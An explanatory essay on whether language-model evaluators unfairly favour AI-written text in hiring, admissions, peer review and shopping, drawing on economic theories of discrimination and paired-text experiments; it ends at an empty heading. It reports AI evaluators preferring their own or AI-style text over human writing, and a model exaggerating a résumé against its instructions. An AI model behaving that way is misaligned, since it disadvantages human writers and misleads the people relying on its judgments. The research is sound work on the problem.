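# When a machine evaluator's preference for AI-style text is unfair bias

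## Machine evaluators and the texts they judge

Employers, universities, scientific conferences and shoppers have more to read than they can manage, and many now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for part of the reading. A language model that scores texts or chooses between them is a machine evaluator. Applicants, authors and sellers also use language models to draft or polish much of the text these evaluators judge. In experiments, machine evaluators often favour AI-written text over human-written text with the same content. This preference may be a fair judgment of quality or an unjust bias against people who do their own writing, and the two are hard to tell apart from the outside.

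One job seeker with more than twenty years in customer service has a résumé summary that opens with "Dedicated, Driven, and Dynamic", goes on to "motivated to maintain customer satisfaction" and ends with a "solid team player". In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang told language models to polish summaries like this one while keeping every skill, job and claim the same. OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo produced a "committed and results-oriented professional" who is "highly motivated to enhance customer satisfaction". The researchers then had the model act as a résumé screener and pick the stronger of two candidates. Given an original summary and a polished one, it mostly picked the candidate with the polished summary.

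Both texts describe the same candidate and the same twenty years, but the polishing changed a little more than the grammar. It replaced "motivated" with "highly motivated" and "maintain" with "enhance", although the instructions ruled out exaggeration.

### How a language model judges

A language model continues text. To use one as an evaluator, someone writes a prompt that states a task and criteria, adds the material to be judged, and treats the model's continuation as the verdict. The screening prompt that Xu and colleagues used is a few lines long. It assigns the model the role of résumé screener and lists relevance, skills and experience as criteria, but not the quality of the prose. It mentions a job position without saying which job, and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer.

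Criteria in a prompt influence the model, but it doesn't apply them like a formula that scores experience and ignores adjectives. It responds to all the text it is given, including the wording, and a one-letter answer doesn't show what decided its choice.

According to *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), machine evaluators usually either choose between two texts or give a single text a numerical score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a typical prompt for each. For the choice, the model answers A, B or tie. For the score, it rates a reply from 0 to 100 on helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and returns only the number. Scores suit work that needs an absolute standard, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives the example of grading one student's solution against a rubric (a written marking scheme).

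Some evaluators fill in a longer form. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) adapts the review form of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Its AI reviewers grade a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from poor to excellent, rate the paper on a six-level scale from strong reject to strong accept, and recommend whether to accept it. The researchers ran the language models both with and without having them write a review before grading, since a model may judge differently after reasoning about the paper.

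The arrangement affects how a small liking for AI-style text shows up. (AI-style text is text with the wording and structure typical of language models, whether a model wrote it or only revised it.) As a simplification, suppose the evaluator's impression of a text is

*s* = *q* + *b*,

where *q* covers everything the criteria mention and *b* is a small bonus for AI style. Give the evaluator two texts with the same *q* and force it to choose. If its judgement were perfectly steady, *b* would settle every such pair, however tiny it was. On a six-level scale the same *b* might disappear in the rounding. So a model that picks the AI-written text nine times in ten may like it only slightly better. A rate of choice measures how consistently a preference tips the balance, and a slight preference can be very consistent. How much harm it does depends on how many of the real decisions are close.

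### Where machine evaluators are in use

Hiring is the most familiar case. In a December 2025 survey by SHRM, an American association for human-resources professionals, 27 percent of organisations used AI in recruiting, and 60 percent of those with at least 5,000 employees used it somewhere in human resources. These figures include many uses that involve no judgement of applicants, such as scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements. They are therefore an upper limit on the share of surveyed organisations that use machine evaluators in recruiting, and the true share is probably much lower.

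*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of a major AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI-written review. The AI review included no scores or recommendations and accompanied at least two reviews by humans. Among the reviewers and committee members who answered a survey, 13.8 percent said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

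University admissions offices are also trying machine evaluators. Virginia Tech used to have two people score each application essay on a 12-point scale. It now pairs one person with a language model, and brings in a second person when the two scores differ by more than two points (Virginia Tech, 2025). People make the final decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that several other colleges had approached the university about the tool and were wary of a backlash. By January 2026, admissions departments across the United States were turning to AI for help with essays and transcripts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026).

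These systems differ a lot in power. A machine evaluator becomes an AI gatekeeper when its verdict determines whether someone gets an opportunity, such as an interview, a sale or a publication. AAAI's reviewer was hardly a gatekeeper, since it gave no verdict and people could disregard its comments. Virginia Tech's model is a borderline case. It cannot reject anyone, but an essay gets another look when the model's judgment differs from the human reader's, so any preference it has for a style of prose will affect which essays are looked at again.

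Shopping agents come closest to a machine evaluator deciding alone. The prompt in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) instructs the model to choose one product for a typical person based on the title or description, the price and the customer ratings. When such an agent completes the purchase itself, the other sellers lose the sale before any human sees their listings. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that roughly 23 percent of consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025, although "assisted" includes much lighter help than completing the purchase.

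### Four preferences that look alike

"AI favours AI" can mean four different things, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

A machine evaluator may prefer AI-style text. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) paired a human-written advertisement with a model-written one for the same product, and did the same with abstracts of scientific papers and plot summaries of films. Nothing in the prompt identified the author. If the evaluator prefers the model's version, something in the prose must be responsible, but the evaluator need not recognise that a machine wrote it. Here, AI-for-AI preference means choosing an option described in AI-written text over the same option described in human-written text.

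Self-preference is narrower: it is a model's tendency to favour text it generated over text from people or other models. Xu and colleagues test both comparisons. If GPT-4o prefers its own summary to a human one, it might favour its own writing in particular or AI-style text in general. Comparing its summary with one from DeepSeek or Llama can separate these explanations. The difference matters to job applicants because a general preference for AI style helps anyone who uses a chatbot, while self-preference helps those who use the same chatbot as the employer.

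A reaction to a label is a separate matter, because the text stays fixed and only the information about its author changes. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes an experiment in which people and models judged the same literary texts with no labels, with true labels and with the labels swapped. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the judge is told that a piece of work is its own or another's, regardless of who produced it. Leysen and colleagues vary only the statement in which a paper's authors disclose how they used AI. An evaluator might favour AI-style text when given no information about the author but mark the same text down when told that a machine produced it, so a test with labels cannot replace a blind one.

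Last, a model might prefer AI agents to people as advisers or partners. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) examines whether a model yields more readily to a majority of AI peers than to a majority of humans. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compares models' stated trust in a human expert and an algorithm with their choice between the two. This kind of preference has little to do with writing style, so a model could trust human experts more and still favor AI-style résumés.

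The question of unfair bias against human writers mostly concerns AI-for-AI preference, with self-preference as a special case that often gets mixed in.

### Pitch and object

Laurito and colleagues had their models choose a product, not the better advertisement. The advertisement is the pitch, the text that presents something, and the product is the object, the thing presented. Most arguments about whether a machine evaluator is biased depend on which of the two it was supposed to judge.

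A judge in an essay contest is right to prefer the more fluent essay, because the writing is what is being judged. If a model wrote that essay, the complaint is about cheating or the rules. In a product listing, the writing only promotes the product, and a better description doesn't improve the product itself. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) provides an especially clear example in software tools that AI agents find in public directories, where each provider writes its own entry. A provider can add praise such as "a world-class weather forecast tool" without making a checkable claim or changing the tool. Polish in the entry is therefore irrelevant to choosing a tool, unless it happens to go with better tools.

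Many texts both present something else and are themselves part of what is being judged. An admissions essay presents the applicant and is also a sample of the applicant's writing. A scientific paper matters mainly for its results, but the ICLR form also grades presentation, so clear prose can legitimately raise that score, though it should not raise the score for soundness. A welder's résumé summary serves almost entirely to present the welder, while a copywriter's is also partly a sample of the work. The screening prompt in the opening case didn't name the job, so we can't tell how much the writing should have counted.

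The word "quality" is ambiguous in the same way. Xu and colleagues control for "content quality", by which they mean how effectively a résumé conveys the candidate's information, including its clarity, fluency and organisation. They expressly exclude the candidate's qualifications. An evaluator can correctly judge that one summary is better written, but that judgement doesn't show which candidate to interview.

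### Quality signal or unfair bias

Defenders of the machine's choice can argue that AI style is a quality signal, a feature of the text that predicts how good the object is. Sellers who take trouble over a listing may also take trouble over the product, and applicants who use new tools well may make better employees. The opposite is equally plausible, since people with weak material have the most to gain from polish, so plausibility alone can't show whether AI style signals quality.

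To support the claim, a defender would have to show that, among the texts the evaluator actually receives, AI-style pitches tend to describe better objects. This link would have to hold after accounting for the other information available to the evaluator, such as price, ratings or years of experience. The evaluator's preference would also have to be about as strong as the link.

A model-written summary can differ from a human one in information as well as style. In their main design, Xu and colleagues deleted the human summary and had each model write a new one from the rest of the résumé. One applicant had described a friendly attitude and a talent for network problems. GPT-4-turbo's replacement mentioned work in education and healthcare, a degree, and fluency in English and Twi, a Ghanaian language. The evaluator saw only the two summaries and might reasonably have chosen the one with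 more facts. The customer-service pair isolates style much better because the polished version adds almost no information.

Those who see unfair bias have to show first that style moves the verdict while the object stays the same. A paired-text experiment, in which the evaluator compares two texts about one object that differ in who wrote them, can do that. It can't do the rest. Suppose AI style really did predict better candidates. A sensible evaluator that believed it was comparing two different people would then pick the polished summary, and would be wrong in this pair only because the experimenters had secretly used the same person twice. So the critic also has to show that the evaluator gives style more weight than its real link with quality supports. (Economists would add that the excess might come from a mistaken belief or from a plain taste for one kind of author.)

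Laurito and colleagues presume, until someone shows otherwise, that treating AI prose as evidence of a better product is a faulty inference. To check this, they compare the machine's choices with those of human readers who don't know who wrote each text. They argue that any real quality signal in the prose should sway people too, so the rate at which people choose items with AI-written pitches is a plausible upper limit on what quality can explain. If the machine chooses those items more often than people do, the excess looks like bias.

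This working rule is reasonable but has two weak points. A machine might detect a real signal that human readers miss, and the gap between machine and human preferences would then overstate the bias. Smooth prose can also mislead people, so machine and human could agree closely and both be wrong about the product. Only evidence about the products themselves would settle either doubt.

Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", the cost of the AI writing help people need for a machine evaluator to treat them equally. If the evaluator's preference for AI-style text is a bias, people who pay for this help are paying to remove a disadvantage unrelated to what they offer. If the style was at first a reliable sign of quality, it becomes less reliable with each weak applicant who pays for the same polish.

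## How economists explain unequal treatment, and how it applies to a machine

Economists define discrimination as different treatment of otherwise identical people from different groups. Their best-known test for it closely resembles a paired-text experiment. Researchers send employers matching résumés under names that suggest different ethnic groups, and count the replies. Laurito and colleagues modelled their own tests on a Swedish study of this kind, with AI or human prose in place of a Swedish- or Arab-sounding name. A gap in replies shows that the name matters but not why, which economists have debated since the 1950s. For most of that time they considered two explanations, that employers dislike a group or that they correctly expect less of it. More recently, some have seriously considered a third, that employers wrongly expect less of it.

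### Taste

Few economists considered racial discrimination part of their field before Gary Becker published *The Economics of Discrimination* in 1957, according to *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* (Chicago Booth Review, 2015). Becker treated prejudice as a preference like any other. An employer has a taste for discrimination if he would give up money to avoid contact with a group. The encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Taste For* also describes nepotism, which means giving up income to associate with a group.

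A machine's preference for AI style would be closer to nepotism. It would work like the style bonus *b* in the earlier formula, except that this part, *d*, would come from taste alone. If *d* is 5, a product with a human-written pitch has to look five points better to tie with one whose pitch is AI-written.

Becker stressed that discrimination also hurts the discriminator. An employer who turns away a cheaper and equally productive worker makes less profit, or, as Becker put it in 1993, "I'm losing" (quoted by the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation). Kenneth Arrow objected that if employers differ in their prejudice, the unprejudiced ones earn more and should eventually take over the market, and the wage gap should disappear. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) describes one answer to this objection. When looking for work takes time, a worker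 who knows that some employers will refuse to hire him accepts less from the others. Even unprejudiced firms can then offer him a lower wage, and competition need not drive the prejudiced ones out.

With a machine evaluator, somebody else bears the cost. If a shopping agent chooses the worse of two kettles because a chatbot wrote its listing, the shopper gets the worse kettle and the model loses nothing. Competition could still do some work if the shopper noticed and switched to another model, but the other model would have to be different. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed Laurito and colleagues' data, in which the same five models wrote and judged the texts. Every one of the five chose products with GPT-4's descriptions over the human-written alternative 77 to 95 percent of the time. ("Taste" in that title is looser than Becker's, since these percentages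 alone can't rule out a belief about quality.)

### Accurate belief

An employer who has no preference between groups may still treat them differently. Edmund Phelps showed how in 1972. Employers can't observe how productive an applicant will be, so they rely on an imperfect score, such as a test result, and on what they know about the applicant's group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write the score as true quality plus a random error. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

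expected quality = (1 − γ) × group mean + γ × text score.

(Phelps and his successors had test scores in mind; "text score" here is the score that an evaluator gives a pitch.) The weight γ is the score's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality:

γ = Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

The evaluator's estimate equals the individual's score when the score's reliability is 1, and the group's average when it is 0. For reliabilities in between, the estimate lies between the two, and it is closer to the group's average when the score is less reliable.

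Now suppose that products average 60 out of 100 in quality, whether or not their sellers use AI help. The text score has a reliability of 0.7 for human-written pitches but only 0.3 for AI-style pitches, because there the score depends so much on the chatbot and the prompt.

| Text score | Expected quality if AI-style | Expected quality if human-written |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 66 | 74 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
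| 40 | 54 | 46 |

An excellent AI-style pitch is weaker evidence of an excellent product, so the evaluator discounts it by eight points compared with a human pitch that scored the same. A bad AI-style pitch is also weaker evidence of a bad product, so the evaluator rates it eight points higher than an equally bad human pitch.

These differences cancel out over the whole range, so both groups receive an average estimate of 60. Aigner and Cain therefore refused to call this economic discrimination. Onuchic distinguishes individual-level discrimination, where people with the same score receive different estimates, from group-level discrimination, where one group does better on average than an equally able group. The example has only individual-level discrimination.

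That is less reassuring at a gate, which admits some people and rejects the rest instead of paying everyone according to the estimate. If the bar is an expected quality of 70, a human-written pitch needs a text score of about 74 and an AI-style pitch needs about 93. If the bar is only 50, because the aim is to screen out the worst pitches, the human-written pitch needs about 46 and the AI-style pitch about 27. So equal averages and accurate beliefs can still produce unequal admission, and which style is disadvantaged depends on how selective the gate is. When an employer interviews ten of five hundred applicants, accurate beliefs in this example put AI-style applications at a strong disadvantage.

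Most of the worry about machine evaluators is that they favor AI-style text. If AI help makes writing less informative, that alone can't explain why an evaluator would give an AI-style pitch the same bonus at every score, least of all at the top. One possible explanation is that AI-style pitches come with better products on average. If the two groups' pitches are equally reliable, the formula then gives a constant gap of (1 − γ) times the difference in averages. Taste or a mistaken belief about the averages would also produce a constant gap. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference that is independent of the candidate's quality. That fits a constant bonus fairly well, but any of these three explanations could account for it.

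### Beliefs that make themselves true

Phelps took the groups' averages as given. In 1973, Arrow noted that employers' expectations can help create them. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury turned this idea into a model twenty years later. In their model, two groups of workers start out identical. Each worker decides whether to invest in acquiring a skill, and employers see only the worker's group and the result of a noisy test of the skill. If employers expect fewer skilled workers in one group, they require higher test scores from its members. Acquiring the skill then improves those workers' chances less, so fewer of them acquire it, which confirms the employers' expectations.

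A small example with invented numbers shows how this might work with sellers and a shopping agent. Each seller can pay to make its product good. The cost is spread evenly between 0 and 100 across sellers, and a sale is worth 100. A good product's listing comes across as strong 30 percent of the time, middling 60 percent and weak 10 percent. For a bad product, the figures are 10, 30 and 60 percent. The agent buys when it estimates at least a 40 percent chance that the product is good.

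Suppose the agent expects half of the products with AI-style listings to be good. It then gives a product with a middling listing a 67 percent chance of being good, which is high enough to buy, so it buys from both strong and middling listings. A good product sells 90 percent of the time and a bad one 40 percent. Making the product good is therefore worth 50 to the seller, and the half of sellers with costs below 50 do it, as the agent expected. Now suppose the same agent expects only a fifth of the products with human-written listings to be good. It gives a product with a middling listing a 33 percent chance of being good, which is too low to buy, and one with a strong listing 43 percent, which is high enough. A good product now sells 30 percent of the time and a bad one 10 percent, so making it good is worth only 20, and a fifth of sellers do it, again as the agent expected.

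Both expectations are correct, even though the two sets of sellers did not differ at the start. A single agent that trusted middling human-written listings would only buy more bad products. The sellers who write their own listings would need many agents to change together.

Laurito and colleagues cite Coate and Loury for a similar worry, that disparities that begin with bias may later support statistically valid discrimination. AI style makes this easier because a seller can change groups by using a chatbot to write the listing. If the agents favour AI style and the sellers with the best products switch first, the remaining human-written listings will describe worse products. If the sellers with the worst products switch first, the opposite happens. Evidence that AI style predicts quality today therefore wouldn't show that the preference was justified when it began. The formula also can't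 settle the moral question of whether a belief that has made itself true excuses the unequal treatment.

### Mistaken belief

In all of these models, employers' beliefs are correct. Aigner and Cain defended this assumption with an argument about competition. Employers who misjudge a group lose money, just as prejudiced employers do, but without the satisfaction of acting on a prejudice. Aigner and Cain therefore found a theory of discrimination based on mistakes harder to accept than one based on tastes. In a footnote, they allowed that the mistake could survive if all current and potential employers made it.

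That was a remote possibility for human employers, but it is less remote when a few language models do the first reading for a large part of a market. The agreement among Żatuchin's five models is at least a hint of this. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) gives more ordinary reasons why false beliefs persist. People rely on stereotypes or don't know how applicants came to apply. They also often get little feedback, because an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done.

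Inaccurate statistical discrimination is different treatment that comes from a false belief about a group. Economists had mostly overlooked it. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers on discrimination published in ten leading economics journals from 1990 to 2018. Nearly half tested whether the cause was taste or belief, but only seven of the 105 tested whether the beliefs might be false.

The omission matters because choices alone can't separate the three sources. Let the reliability be 0.5 for both kinds of text, and suppose that the evaluator rates an AI-style pitch five points above a human-written one with the same text score. Write Δμ for how much better, on average, the evaluator believes products with AI-style pitches to be. The two possible sources of the gap then have to add up to five:

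*d* + 0.5 × Δμ = 5.

A taste of 5 with no believed difference fits the result. So does a believed difference of 10 with no taste, or a taste of 2 with a believed difference of 6. Even a slight taste against AI style, −2, fits if the believed difference is 14. Bohren and colleagues call a set of combinations like this an isodiscrimination curve, and here it is a straight line. A very thorough paired-text experiment can establish which line the evaluator is on, but not where it is on that line.

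The line also doesn't show whether the belief is true. The evaluator that believes in a difference of 10 makes the same choices whether the real difference is 10 or zero. Data on the products' real quality, which an outcome test would supply, can sometimes rule out accurate beliefs as the explanation. But a researcher who then assumes that the evaluator's beliefs are correct will attribute to taste the choices that came from mistaken beliefs.

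Bohren and colleagues showed how large that error can be. They recruited 589 people from the United States and India to answer 50 maths questions, and another 577 to act as employers and make wage offers after seeing short profiles. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the two nationalities had done equally well. When asked, the employers said they expected Americans to do much worse, and this false belief accounted for most of the gap. Anyone making the usual assumption would have concluded instead that the employers had something against Americans. The researchers then told the employers the true averages and asked for ten more offers, which moved towards the truth.

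A researcher who can't ask about beliefs can still separate them from taste by varying the amount of evidence. Suppose an agent sees one customer review of each product, with a reliability of 0.5. A second review of the same kind raises the reliability to about 0.67, and nine reviews raise it to 0.9. The believed difference of 10 then produces a gap of 5 points with one review, 3.3 with two and 1 with nine, while a taste of 5 produces a gap of 5 points however many reviews the agent sees. The extra evidence has to be of the same kind, because a different kind might be more reliable for one group than for the other. The method also doesn't show whether the belief is true.

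### Tastes and beliefs in a machine

Laurito and colleagues describe two ways a model could go wrong when it favours an AI-style pitch. It might have a "task-misaligned preference", giving weight to AI style for its own sake although its task was to find the best product. This corresponds to taste. Or it might wrongly infer the product's quality from the style, which corresponds to mistaken belief. Accurate belief corresponds to a sound inference, where AI style is a real sign of quality and the model gives it about the right weight.

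They define "discrimination" more narrowly than economists do, as a pattern of choices that tracks who someone is when identity isn't a guide to anything relevant to the choice. A model that correctly treated AI style as a sign of quality wouldn't discriminate in this sense, but many economists would call this accurate discrimination. This difference in definition could explain much of the disagreement over whether AI "discriminates against humans."

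The cause of the preference also affects what might fix it. If the cause is a mistaken belief, the right information might be enough. If it is a taste, information wouldn't change it, so someone would have to retrain the model or hide the style from it. If it is a sound inference, removing the preference makes the model's choices less accurate, and someone has to decide whether that is worth it.

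One objection is that language models have neither tastes nor beliefs. They calculate which words are likely to come next, and that calculation need not involve anything like a fondness for chatbots or an opinion about people who write their own listings. On this view, the economists' terms are metaphors, and it makes no sense to ask whether a taste or a belief is the true cause of a model's preference.

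Economists distinguish tastes from beliefs by how choices change when information changes, without observing employers' thoughts. The distinction can therefore apply to a machine whether or not it feels anything. In Bohren and colleagues' model, a taste is a hiring threshold that differs between groups, and a belief is whatever leads the evaluator to estimate quality differently for two groups given the same evidence. A machine evaluator's preference for AI style behaves like a belief if it shrinks as the evaluator receives more reviews, and like a taste if it stays the same.

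Some evidence suggests that models show such patterns, though it concerns race, gender and disability. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had 29 language models make hiring decisions about invented candidates in 177 occupations. Overall, the models trained to follow instructions favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates. When a profile left out work experience, though, models marked down all three groups further. The formula predicts this for an evaluator with a low opinion of a group's average, because group membership matters more when there is less other evidence. The researchers call the behaviour consistent with statistical discrimination and leave open whether the implied beliefs are true.

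*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that resembles unequal reliability. The model showed little average discrimination against minorities, but it weighted signs of productivity differently across demographic groups. An audit that compared only averages could have missed this.

The economists' terms can apply to a machine, but their tests can't be used unchanged. If a human employer changes their offers after being told that two groups perform equally well, the change suggests that the employer's belief was wrong. A language model given the same information in a prompt may treat it as a hint about the answer the user wants. This also makes it hard to interpret the remedies that Xu and colleagues tried. They told models to ignore where a résumé came from and attend to its substance, and separately they pooled the main model's vote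 with those of smaller models. Across the models, these measures cut the preference for a model's own résumés over human ones by 17 to 63 percent. That reduction is useful to an employer, but it is little evidence of whether the preference came from a taste or a belief, because a model following instructions could suppress either.

A graded test might do better. A researcher could tell the model in one run that products with AI-style pitches are 10 points better on average, and in another that they are 20 points better. At a reliability of 0.5, an evaluator that treats this information as evidence should raise its estimates for those products by 5 points in the first run and 10 in the second. A model that only takes the information as a hint to favor those products is less likely to match these amounts. Asking the model what it believes is easier but risky, because its stated trust can differ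 from its choices, as the earlier work on human experts and algorithms suggests.

### Direct and systemic discrimination

In the cases so far, the evaluator responds to the group itself, or to a style that marks the group. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, call this direct discrimination and argue that economists' usual methods miss a good deal of other discrimination. Their example is the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The power company required a high-school diploma from employees who wanted to transfer to other jobs. It applied the rule to everyone, but Black employees were less likely to have a diploma, partly because of discrimination in schools. The diploma had no bearing on whether they could do the work. The Court ruled against the company.

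Bohren, Hull and Imas define total discrimination as the gap between groups among equally qualified people. Systemic discrimination is what remains after subtracting direct discrimination. It arises because earlier or parallel decisions elsewhere have changed what the evaluator sees. To measure systemic discrimination, a researcher has to decide what "equally qualified" means. Duke Power treated equally qualified people alike if the term means holding the same diploma, but not if it means being able to do the job.

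AI help can create such a gap even when the evaluator has no preference for AI style. Suppose two sellers have products with a quality of 70. One writes her own listing, which scores 70. The other uses a chatbot, which adds ten points of polish, so his listing scores 80. An evaluator that ignores who wrote each listing applies the same formula to both, with a mean of 60 and a reliability of 0.5. It estimates 65 for her product and 70 for his. The evaluator doesn't discriminate directly, but it still rates equally good products five points apart. More text from the same two sellers would widen the gap, because higher reliability gives the polish more weight, and at a reliability of 0.9 the gap is nine points.

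Aigner and Cain considered a constant error of this sort "inconsequential", since an employer who knows about it can subtract it. But people don't seem to do this very well. In one experiment in *Systemic Discrimination*, the researchers randomly split workers into two groups and gave recommenders performance scores shifted up for one group and down for the other. Separate evaluators saw only the recommenders' assessments. Everyone knew about the shift and that the groups were random, and the researchers paid them to be accurate. The recommenders corrected for part of the shift, and the evaluators made no significant correction for the rest.

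The same paper reports an experiment in which hiring managers rated three sets of résumés. The first set had typically white names, and the second had typically Black names and similar work experience. The third had Black names and the thinner experience that earlier discrimination would have left those applicants with. The managers rated the third set about a fifth of a standard deviation below the first, although they knew why the experience differed. The names alone had little effect, so a standard résumé test would have found almost no difference.

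Whether a preference for AI style is direct or systemic depends on which groups one compares. It is direct between AI-assisted and unassisted writers, because the evaluator responds to the style that distinguishes them. It is systemic between people who can afford good AI tools and people who can't, because wealth affects the evaluation only through the prose. Laurito and colleagues also suggest, though they can't settle this with their data, that AI prose may win partly because it lacks the traces of class, ethnicity or nationality that human prose sometimes carries. In that case, some of the apparent bias against humans would be an older bias against people of particular classes, ethnicities or nationalities.

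Wording can carry a disadvantage from one decision to the next. In the journal version of their paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) report a field experiment in which differences between the language of recommendation letters for women and for men led to systemic discrimination in hiring for science and engineering jobs. Showing the same for AI style would require measuring both how much the style changes the verdict and how much more often it appears in one group's texts than in another's. A paired-text experiment measures only the effect on the verdict.

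## Experiments that change only who wrote the text

Two large sets of paired-text experiments have measured that effect, one on products, papers and films, and the other on résumés. In both, language models strongly preferred AI-written text. The AI text may have been better than the human text, and the two teams dealt with that possibility in different ways.

### Products, papers and films

Laurito and colleagues collected 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each came with a human-written marketplace listing, abstract or Wikipedia plot summary. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the open models Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen 2.5 wrote competing descriptions and later served as the evaluators.

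The writing models received very different source material in the three experiments. For each product, GPT-4 first reduced the human listing to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list and the product's title. For each paper, the model received the full text without the abstract, plus an instruction about length, because its abstracts otherwise ran two to three times as long as the human-written ones. For each film, it received only the title and year, so it relied on its training data for the plot.

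The evaluator then received two descriptions of the same item and had to choose one. A 2024 draft by Laurito and colleagues includes two of the prompts. In the product prompt, the evaluator must recommend one product to a client, even if the two are "more or less functionally identical". In the paper prompt, it must choose which paper to include in a literature review that has room for only one. The evaluator received each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

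The human readers in the comparison were 13 research assistants, who chose between human pitches and pitches by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

| Item | Writer of the AI pitch | Models choosing the AI-pitched item | People choosing the AI-pitched item | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 |
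| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

The product result stands out because people leaned against the AI-written listings, while the models leaned heavily towards them. It is also the best controlled of the three comparisons, because the list of features kept the AI writer fairly close to the facts in the human listing. The film comparison is the least controlled, since a model writing from memory can leave out much of the plot or invent some of it. With GPT-3.5's film summaries, people and models had almost the same preferences.

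When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as the writer, the rate at which models chose the AI-written text rose by 23 points for products, 18 for paper abstracts and 14 for films. For people, the increases were 7, 12 and 1 points. A good part of what the models liked about GPT-4's writing therefore seems to have appealed to people too in the case of abstracts, but hardly any of it did in the case of films.

### How much weight the human baseline can bear

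Laurito and colleagues assume that quality can explain a machine evaluator's preference for AI-written text only up to how often people choose that text. In the product experiment, people chose the item with the AI-written pitch less than half the time, so under this assumption quality explains none of the evaluator's preference there.

The 2024 draft conceded that models might be "superhuman" shoppers, though it considered a bias more likely. The limit would also be wrong if people disliked AI prose for its own sake. Someone who is tired of chatbot adjectives may pass over a listing because of its tone, whatever it suggests about the kettle. In that case the 36 percent mixes a judgement of quality with a human taste, and the true limit is higher. (The journal version does consider the opposite case, an "AI charisma" that wins over people and models alike.)

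Differences in random error could also explain why the models pick AI-written text more often than people do. Suppose that people and models all consider the AI-written abstract better by the same slight amount, and that every judgement contains some random error. The judge with smaller errors will pick the AI-written abstract more often. If the errors follow a bell curve and people's errors are a little under three times as large as the models', the same slight advantage can produce rates of 78 percent for the models and 61 percent for people. The same ratio of errors also reproduces the film figures of 70 and 58 percent almost exactly. So for papers, and for films with GPT-4's pitches, the models may have been more consistent than the human assistants without having a stronger preference for AI prose.

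Random error can't explain the product result. It moves a rate towards 50 percent but never past it, and the rates for people and models were on opposite sides of 50 percent.

The human sample was also tiny, with only six assistants judging each kind of item. If one assistant who had split her choices evenly had instead picked the AI-pitched item every time, the group's rate would have risen by about eight points. That is most of the 12-point gap for films, but a small part of the 53-point gap for products. The assistants could also answer that they had no preference, whereas the product prompt instructed the models to choose regardless. Laurito and colleagues call the human test preliminary and say its findings are not definitive.

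The 2024 draft called the diagnosis of bias inconclusive for papers, partly because an abstract is a sample of the paper's style. The journal version counts the difference between human and machine preference rates as evidence of bias for papers too. The draft's caution seems more justified.

The models may only have been breaking ties, since the prompt warned them that the products might be functionally identical, and they were. A shopper who can't tell two offers apart loses nothing by taking the one with the nicer description. But this still hurts a seller who loses every tie, and ties are common in a marketplace with many nearly identical products.

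### When the order hides the preference

Language models often favour an option because of its place in the prompt, which researchers call position bias. In the product experiment, Llama 3.1 chose the first item 73 percent of the time. GPT-4 did the same with films. With papers, Qwen 2.5 chose the first abstract only 40 percent of the time.

Reversing the order keeps position bias from helping one writer over the other, but the bias can still make a preference look weaker than it is. Laurito and colleagues give an example. Suppose a model takes the first item in 80 percent of its choices, whatever the text, and in the other 20 percent picks the AI-written pitch nine times out of ten. The AI-written pitch comes first half the time, so the model picks it in

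0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

of all cases. A 90 percent preference shows up as 58 percent.

The same reasoning gives a rough maximum for the preference that can be recorded in real models. A model that chooses the first item 73 percent of the time could be choosing it regardless of the text in 46 percent of cases and splitting the other 54 percent evenly between first and second. Even if it picked the AI-written pitch every time it took the text into account, its recorded rate couldn't exceed 77 percent. GPT-4's recorded preference in the film experiment may therefore seriously understate its actual preference. Laurito and colleagues did not correct for this, but they note that a correction could strengthen their result for some models.

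Asking a model to choose between two texts may make a preference more visible than it would be in ordinary use. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which models chose between a man's and a woman's résumé with matched qualifications. The models picked the woman's more often, but the difference nearly disappeared when they assessed résumés one at a time. If the preference for AI style works the same way, an employer who scores applications one at a time will see less of it than these experiments suggest.

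### Résumés with only the summary rewritten

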